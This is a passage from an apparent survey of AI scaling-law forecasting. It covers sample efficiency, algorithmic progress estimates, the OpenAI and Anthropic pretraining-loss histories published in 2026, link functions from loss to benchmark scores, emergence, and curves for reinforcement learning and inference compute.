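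Children also see, touch and act, so counting words leaves out most of their data. *Baby Scale* (2026) offers some support for this objection. Language models trained on transcripts of the speech around individual children improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Sight and touch may supply what the transcripts lack. However, the synthetic text had no pictures either, so its content must explain at least part of the difference. Children blind from birth also learn to speak, so vision is unlikely to account for a gap of four or five orders of magnitude.

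The objection that children and models have different objectives seems stronger. A language model has to predict every token of legal contracts, computer code and web pages in dozens of languages, and no person could match its loss. A child learns to talk about a much narrower world and gets corrections and replies. The gap in word counts therefore overstates the gap in efficiency, though nobody has measured by how much. It is still good evidence that better methods exist for learning everyday language, but much weaker evidence that a model could learn everything in a 50-trillion-token dataset from a small fraction of it.

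### Which forecasts depend on sample efficiency

If better training methods can never reduce the data needed by more than a factor of ten, the forecasts most affected are those that extend past the point where human-written text runs out. Under the 20-token rule, a tenfold saving in data supports a hundred times more compute, or five years of growth if compute doubles every nine months. A thousandfold saving would support fifteen years. Both figures are generous because they ignore the extra compute that the methods use.

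A cap would also push back forecast dates for work that leaves few written records. A system that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person can't learn a new job from a few months of experience, however cheap compute becomes. A cap would likewise push back the dates in forecasts that use the human brain as a guide to how much training is enough, since they assume that machines can learn about as efficiently as people.

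A limit on how much data a larger model can save would hardly change most forecasts for the next few years. While fresh text is available, compute-optimal training adds tokens along with parameters, and an additive law's prediction of loss from compute already includes the limit. A trend in benchmark scores over time doesn't depend on future gains in sample efficiency, provided that data keeps growing as it did when the trend was measured. In mathematics and programming, where synthetic data already works well, the limit would make training more expensive but wouldn't set a date when the data runs out.

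## Algorithmic progress and the fall of loss at the frontier

Strong weight decay and ensembles let a developer use extra compute to get by with less data. Since 2012, researchers have also found many ways to reach a given loss with less compute, by changing the architecture, the optimiser or the training text. Forecasters usually combine these savings into the steadily growing multiplier that turns physical compute into effective compute. This multiplier also has a functional form, and over ten years the multiplier can matter as much as the growth of physical compute.

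### Adding time to Chinchilla's law

The simplest way to measure how much compute a new method saves is to compare how much the old and new methods need to reach the same level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results instead. They gathered the test losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They then added time to Hoffmann's equation:

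L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods shrink the size term and the data term. Shrinking the size term has the same effect as adding parameters. For example, if methods shrink it by 20% a year and α is 0.34, a model of fixed size performs each year as if it had 1.9 times as many parameters as the year before. Ho and colleagues call this equivalent parameter count the effective model size, and they define effective data in the same way.

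Because C = 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the rates for effective model size and effective data. If model size and data, in these effective terms, each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, which is the median estimate from the fit (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

At the median rate, better methods multiply the effective compute from a fixed amount of physical compute by 2.7 each year, or by about 20,000 over ten years. Physical compute that doubles every nine months grows 10,000-fold in the same time, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute in a ten-year forecast, measured on a log scale. The rate is also very uncertain, and the ends of its interval give ten-year multipliers of about 400 and 17 million.

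Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted held-out results. Their preferred version omits irreducible loss, which they could not estimate well from their data, and has an R² of about 0.91. Versions with other kinds of scaling exponents, including some that change over time, scored between 0.88 and 0.91. The historical record therefore hardly distinguishes between methods that multiply compute and methods that change how fast loss falls with compute, although the two lead to very different forecasts.

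### Savings that grow with scale

Because the time factors in the equation don't depend on N, D or C, the equation implies that a year of progress saves the same share of compute in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP as in one of 10²⁷. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, better methods then shift the line left without changing its slope. If an innovation instead makes the line steeper, the gap between old and new methods widens with scale, so no single number describes the saving.

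*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, reports evidence that the most important innovation of the period was of this second kind. The team trained a series of transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and a series of LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced after 2017. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, the best runs followed

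Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C. The LSTM's compute grows as C to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as C^0.39. Every thousandfold increase in C multiplies this ratio by about 15. The table is calculated from the published constants.

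| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.47 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 times |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 times |
| 10²⁵ | 0.41 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 47,000 times |

The team's largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so only the top row is close to what they tested.

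Switching from Kaplan's split of compute to Hoffmann's also saves more compute at larger scales, even though it doesn't change the model. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Hoffmann's law gives a saving of 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 times at 10²⁵.

Most other innovations brought small savings. A newer activation function saved a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word order 1.44, and moving the normalisation step ahead of the attention step 1.87. These savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains between the LSTM and a modern transformer gives a factor of 21.7 at a loss of 5.3 nats, but the measured factor was 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies separate gains together will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

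Gundlach et al. estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 had made training 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 compute levels, compared with the figure of 22,000 they take from Ho et al. The transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a log scale. At small scales, Gundlach et al. could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

The total depends on extrapolating the two fitted lines across five orders of magnitude. When the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the saving grows with scale, but estimates of its size at 10²² FLOP or beyond are little more than informed guesses.

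Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If researchers invented nothing new and developers trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year, algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. Since the compute used to train notable models rose steadily between 2012 and 2023, some of the progress that Ho's equation attributes to time may be due to growth in compute.

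A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow has to choose between these readings. If algorithmic progress is a yearly multiplier, slower compute growth does not affect it, but if the saving grows as C^0.39, algorithmic progress slows too. In the second case, the saving from one such innovation grows 36-fold over ten years if compute doubles every nine months, but only 6-fold if it doubles every 18 months.

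### Better data and better models

Gundlach's team estimated from the literature, without running experiments on training text, that better datasets had saved at most a factor of three. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* and got a much larger figure.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset that represented the best open practice of the time. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, and ended with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. They then trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

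Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss would have favored models trained on data similar to the test text. They then calculated how much compute the 2019 methods would need to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, and a simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

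If the two savings multiply, they give a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. That is slower than the factor of 2.7 a year from Ho and colleagues, but the two figures cover different periods, scales and measures of performance.

The largest of these runs used less than a millionth of the compute of MAI-Base-2, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for leading models. Patel and Han give a reason to expect smaller data gains at scale. Bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb much mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large run would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which can do more harm than training on lower-quality text.

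They also think measuring model research by the compute it saves understates its value. Much of that research made very large runs possible by stopping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure the advantage of a model that trains reliably at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Scale and the intelligence explosion

The form of algorithmic progress matters most in forecasts of a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms, which produces better AI researchers, and progress speeds up even though the amount of hardware stays roughly the same. In many models of the process, the outcome depends on one number:

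r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if it is below 1, diminishing returns make progress fade. Forecasters estimate r using data from a period when developers were using more training compute every year.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this makes r too high. Suppose that mixture-of-experts saves a factor of 1.1 on the largest runs when researchers discover it, and a factor of 4 once runs are a thousand times larger. A forecaster looking back from the later date counts a factor of 4. During a software-only explosion, compute would barely grow, so researchers would get only the factor of 1.1.

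How much this inflates r depends on how companies measure progress. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To reproduce the conditions of an explosion, it should instead run the 2026 methods with the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the result matches what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

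Growth rates are logarithms of these factors, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.1 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and no longer imply one. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute grows little in between. This is a guess about internal practice, and Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would settle it.

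The correction also covers only the methods that researchers find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that looks useless or even harmful at small scale may go unnoticed if nobody can afford a larger run. Two weeks before the post on r, Davidson (2026) had accepted in *Updates from METR report* that progress might be much slower if compute couldn't grow and new methods emerged only at new scales. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, which Davidson counted as evidence against this possibility.

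Patel and Han's result also weakens the objection somewhat. They cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make many of the past improvements in data by testing one dataset after another. Small runs would be enough for much of that work if data that helps a small model also helps a large one.

### The loss histories of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer progress at the leading companies from benchmarks and open models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The figures are log-perplexities (another name for loss) on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase.

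Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the equivalent curve for Anthropic's Claude models. The table takes its first two OpenAI values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

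| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies used different text, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't show that its models are better. Only the changes within each column are meaningful.

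According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had become so fast that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. This is some evidence that algorithms can keep improving while the size of training runs stays limited, as they would have to in a software-only explosion. It isn't a clean test, though, because Kaplan also says developers need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

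### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's losses hardly moved for almost three years and then fell quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses by date, joined where the slope changes. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model.

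The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a later update in which METR put the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. METR found a less clear acceleration at Anthropic, and suggested this was partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

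This break occurs at a point in time, unlike the breaks in a broken scaling law, which occur at some amount of compute or data. Loss can start to fall faster without any change in the scaling law's exponents if a company suddenly gets more compute, more data or better methods.

A backlog of research and compute could have had that effect. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI also had compute that it hadn't yet been able to use for pretraining, and a few successively larger runs then lowered the loss in quick steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

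The published losses fit this account well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 on perplexity, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the much earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI had therefore already shown that a larger model could do better, and for a while most of its progress came from post-training.

AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. Davidson thinks additional AI labour has already made it about twice as fast, which could explain only part of the sevenfold change, with a backlog accounting for the rest. The loss should fall more slowly again once a backlog runs out, but faster research should keep it falling quickly.

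Some of the break might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape. OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which tends to raise the loss per token, and the published values may not correct for this. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was and the trend before 2026 would look too flat, but the new tokenizer couldn't have caused the drop in 2026.

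Measuring loss on a single set of code has other limits. The loss would fall, without the model getting better at other text, if the training mix included more code or code that happened to resemble OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that the loss can also shift with how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or with a mismatch between the formats of the test and training text. Loss histories on several kinds of text would show whether the break is general. Combined capability indices show no break at the same time, and METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure.

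### What a line drawn in 2025 would have predicted

The table projects each company's loss to November 2026 along a straight line, as a forecaster with access to these losses could have done in 2025. OpenAI's line starts at GPT-4o's loss in May 2024 and falls at METR's earlier rate of 0.022 a year. Anthropic's line runs through the losses of Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and falls by 0.018 a year.

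| Model in November 2026 | Loss on the line | Actual loss | When the line reaches that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.85 | 0.761 | late 2030 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 0.85 | 0.732 | early 2032 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.248 | 0.237 | mid-2027 |
| Anthropic's internal model | 0.248 | 0.225 | early 2028 |

The line for OpenAI is four to five years too slow, while the one for Anthropic is off by about eight to sixteen months. A curve that levels off would have done even worse for OpenAI. The first three losses in OpenAI's column, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.904, seem to approach a floor of about 0.90, but GPT-4.5 was already below that in early 2025.

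Extending the steep line is no safer, because from the internal model's loss of 0.732 it would reach an impossible loss of zero in 2031. The choice of slope matters even over a short distance. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would reach 0.70 around February 2027 at the recent rate, in the summer of 2027 at the average rate since GPT-4, and in the spring of 2028 at the rate before the break.

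No one outside OpenAI can convert the fall in loss into effective compute without assuming a scaling law. Reducing the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes 31 times as much effective compute under a pure power law with Kaplan's exponent of 0.050. Under a law with a loss floor and Hoffmann's compute exponent of 0.155, it takes 17 times as much if the floor for this text is 0.5, and 2,400 times as much if the floor is 0.7.

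## From loss to capability

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. GPT-4's loss was 0.91. A forecaster in 2023 who correctly predicted when the loss would reach 0.76 would still have had no way of knowing that models would produce new mathematics at that level. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

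Forecasters bridge this gap with a link function, an assumed equation that turns loss into a score. In the best case, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, it has the form

f(y) = a·g(L) + b

where y is the score, L is the loss, and f and g are transformations, such as logarithms, that make the relation a straight line. Gadre and colleagues, for example, used

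y = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where y is the error rate on a set of tests and ε is roughly the error rate from guessing. Under this form, every fall in loss of a given size multiplies the model's lead over guessing by the same factor, so scores improve faster and faster as loss falls. The best possible score also depends on the scaling law. If loss can't fall below E, the error rate can't fall below ε − k·e^(−γE), so two forecasters who agree on the link but not on the floor will disagree about how good any model can get.

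### Many correct steps in a row

Some scores jump because the task requires many steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The loss on each step is −ln p.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0% |
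| 99% | 0.010 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats, but success on the 1,000-step task rises from one attempt in 23,000 to more than one in three. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the same calculation by analogy with chip factories, which lose a little material at each of hundreds or thousands of steps. It suggests that many seemingly new abilities are improvements in reliability.

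The score rises suddenly when plotted against loss but gradually when plotted against compute. A score of 10% corresponds to a total loss of 2.3 nats across the task's steps, and a score of 90% to a total of 0.105 nats. The loss per step therefore has to fall by a factor of 22, however many steps there are. If it falls with Hoffmann's compute exponent of 0.155, that takes about 400 million times more compute. A longer task shifts the rise to higher compute but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. When a benchmark score goes from 10% to 90% within a few years, something else must be contributing, such as better algorithms, training aimed at the task, or errors on the crucial steps that fall faster than the average loss.

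Mistakes may also not be independent. One reader of the Interconnects post listed three reasons a model might fail on 1% of steps: random slips, a few steps much harder than the rest, or one missing skill that the task repeatedly requires. The formula describes only random slips. A model with a missing skill will fail every task that requires it, no matter how reliable the model is elsewhere.

An alternative is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. If its mistakes are independent, the number of steps it completes half the time is 0.69 divided by the loss per step. If that loss follows a power law in compute, so does the task length, and the sudden jump becomes a straight line on a log-log plot. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found roughly this pattern in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measured task length with METR's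 time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time.

The time horizon also depends on an assumed link function. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend while models' horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range would overestimate how fast they would grow afterward.

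### Fitting a curve before its midpoint

For a benchmark score, the usual link is the logistic curve, a common kind of sigmoid:

S = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

A logistic curve has the form K/(1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint, r is the growth rate, and t can be time, loss with its sign reversed, or the logarithm of compute. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost exactly K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). Early data can therefore determine r and the product K·e^(−rm), but not K and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint slightly later gives nearly the same early scores.

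In the table, the first two curves have a growth rate of 1 per year and the third has a rate of 0.85.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 5.0 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 4.3 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 35% |
| 7 | 88% | 47% | 75% |
| 9 | 98% | 50% | 94% |

On a 200-question benchmark, the curves differ by little more than one question up to year 2. The first curve reaches 90% in year 7, the third reaches it about a year later, and the second never does.

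Forecasters often choose the ceiling in advance, as Pimpale and colleagues did. This makes the fit more stable, but a wrong ceiling shifts the forecast date, and the early data won't reveal the error. A benchmark with faulty answer keys, for example, may have a true ceiling well below 100%. Scores would reveal the ceiling only after more than half of the rise is over.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

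In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. If they were right, a forecaster could learn nothing about such a task from small models, because the scores would be flat until the jump.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. In multi-digit arithmetic, exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit, so the score behaves like the 10-step or 100-step column in the first table. Giving partial credit for each correct digit turned many of the jumps into gradual improvement.

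Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with a smoother scoring rule. Lourie and colleagues cite this among the cases that later researchers have called "stubbornly emergent". They also note that multiple-choice questions are especially prone to sudden jumps. A model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so the probability of the right answer can rise for a long time before it exceeds that of the most likely wrong answer.

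A smoother score helps a forecaster only if it is already changing in small models. The forecaster must also still predict the exact score, because someone who asks for a sum usually needs every digit to be right. The critics of emergence showed that many jumps could have been predicted with better measurements, but not that the jumps were unimportant to users.

### How often test scores follow loss

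Lourie's team checked how often task performance improves smoothly as loss falls, using 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse which training data looked better. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When Lourie's team measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. When they measured loss on source code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage,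 the RedPajama models looked better by one measure of loss and the C4 models by the other.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains source code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code but doesn't necessarily help the model answer questions about a story. A link function fitted to one mix of training text can therefore fail when the developer changes the mix, even if the scaling law for loss still holds.

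Small differences in how researchers run a test also affect the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results on ten of the tasks with those from a project led by Magnusson, and the trends visibly differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. One known difference is that Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, Magnusson's results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear.

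The figure of 39% comes from small models, many of which could barely do the harder tasks, so it isn't an estimate for today's largest ones. Gadre's team had also extrapolated an average over many tasks, in which the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out. An average is therefore safer to forecast than any single benchmark, but it can hide a sudden change in one important ability.

### Equal losses, different scores

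All these links assume that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities. That was a reasonable approximation when pretraining used nearly all of developers' compute, 90 to 99% according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss is measured before that stage, so it can't reflect the improvement.

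In December 2026, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public index. The figures below come from 机器之心. Losses are comparable only within each company.

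| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

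The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points with no visible change in loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so predicting scores from loss alone would rank those two models in the wrong order. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

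In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss will usually be at least fairly capable, but that its loss doesn't show how much further reinforcement learning can improve it. Kaplan is arguing against OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a safety limit. Still, his best example compares GPT-4.5 and o3, which are both OpenAI models with losses published by OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on comparing companies.

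Capability indices of this kind rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. They assume that a model's benchmark score is a logistic function of the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others but leave the order almost unchanged. A straight line through index scores therefore depends on the curve assumed inside the index as well as on the function assumed to relate loss to the index.

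Loss still has some use. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's November internal model, loss fell by 19% and the score rose by 46 points. Reinforcement learning also expanded over that period, so we can't tell from the table how much it and the lower loss each contributed. METR suggests, according to Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, predicting capability would require a second input besides loss, and that input would need its own scaling law.

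### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. Both looked like straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis:

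accuracy = a + b·log C

This form can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Repeated attempts can produce such a line. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 1,000 make it almost certain. With p at one in 100,000, 1,000 attempts give only a 1% chance. So n attempts solve roughly those problems with p above 1/n. Suppose the values of p for a benchmark's problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to one in a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves about another sixth of the problems, and the line flattens at around a million attempts. The model also needs a way to recognise a correct answer, which is much easier when the answer is a computer program than when it is a business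 plan.

For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve with a ceiling built in:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, some changes to the training recipe raised A, while others mostly changed how quickly a model approached it. Larger models and longer output limits also raised A.

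In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. This supports using the curve to plan a training run, but the extrapolation only doubled the compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

At high compute, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). The failure rate, 1 − R, then follows a power law plus a constant, 1 − A, which corresponds to Hoffmann's E. As with pretraining, the forecaster has to ask whether the constant is really there. The table uses invented values (R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 0.8) to compare the saturating curve with a pure power law for the failure rate that matches it at 1 and 16 times C_mid.

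| Compute relative to C_mid | Problems solved, saturating curve | Problems solved, pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 49% |
| 16 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 59% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 87% |

Under the saturating curve, reinforcement learning can improve this model little more beyond 100 times C_mid. Further progress needs a better base model or a new recipe with a higher ceiling A, so a long-range forecaster has to predict how that ceiling will change from one generation to the next. Under the power law, the developer can keep improving the model with the same recipe, though the compute needed for each further gain rises rapidly.

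Khatri's team had a good reason to choose a bounded curve, since no model can solve more than 100% of a set of problems. But a ceiling on one set needn't limit ability in general, because a model that has stopped improving on those problems could still improve on harder ones if its developer trained it on them.

### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the celebrated scaling laws describe very poor returns. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute. The data required grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem that scales this way tractable. Ord considers the o1 graphs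 even worse, because they show the required compute growing exponentially with accuracy.

The jumps between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were easy to notice, but each model took about 70 times more compute than the one before. Ord adds that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed without changing how that requirement grows. Gundlach's evidence suggests at least one exception, since the compute saved by using transformers instead of LSTMs grew with scale.

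The exponent of 20 also depends on the choice of scaling law. Under Hoffmann's law, which has a floor of 1.69 nats, a model whose loss is below 3.38 can never double its accuracy by Ord's definition, because half its loss would be below the floor. If accuracy is instead defined as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, compute grows as only the 6.5th power of accuracy under the same law, so doubling accuracy takes about 90 times as much compute. Neither definition measures how useful a model is to its users.

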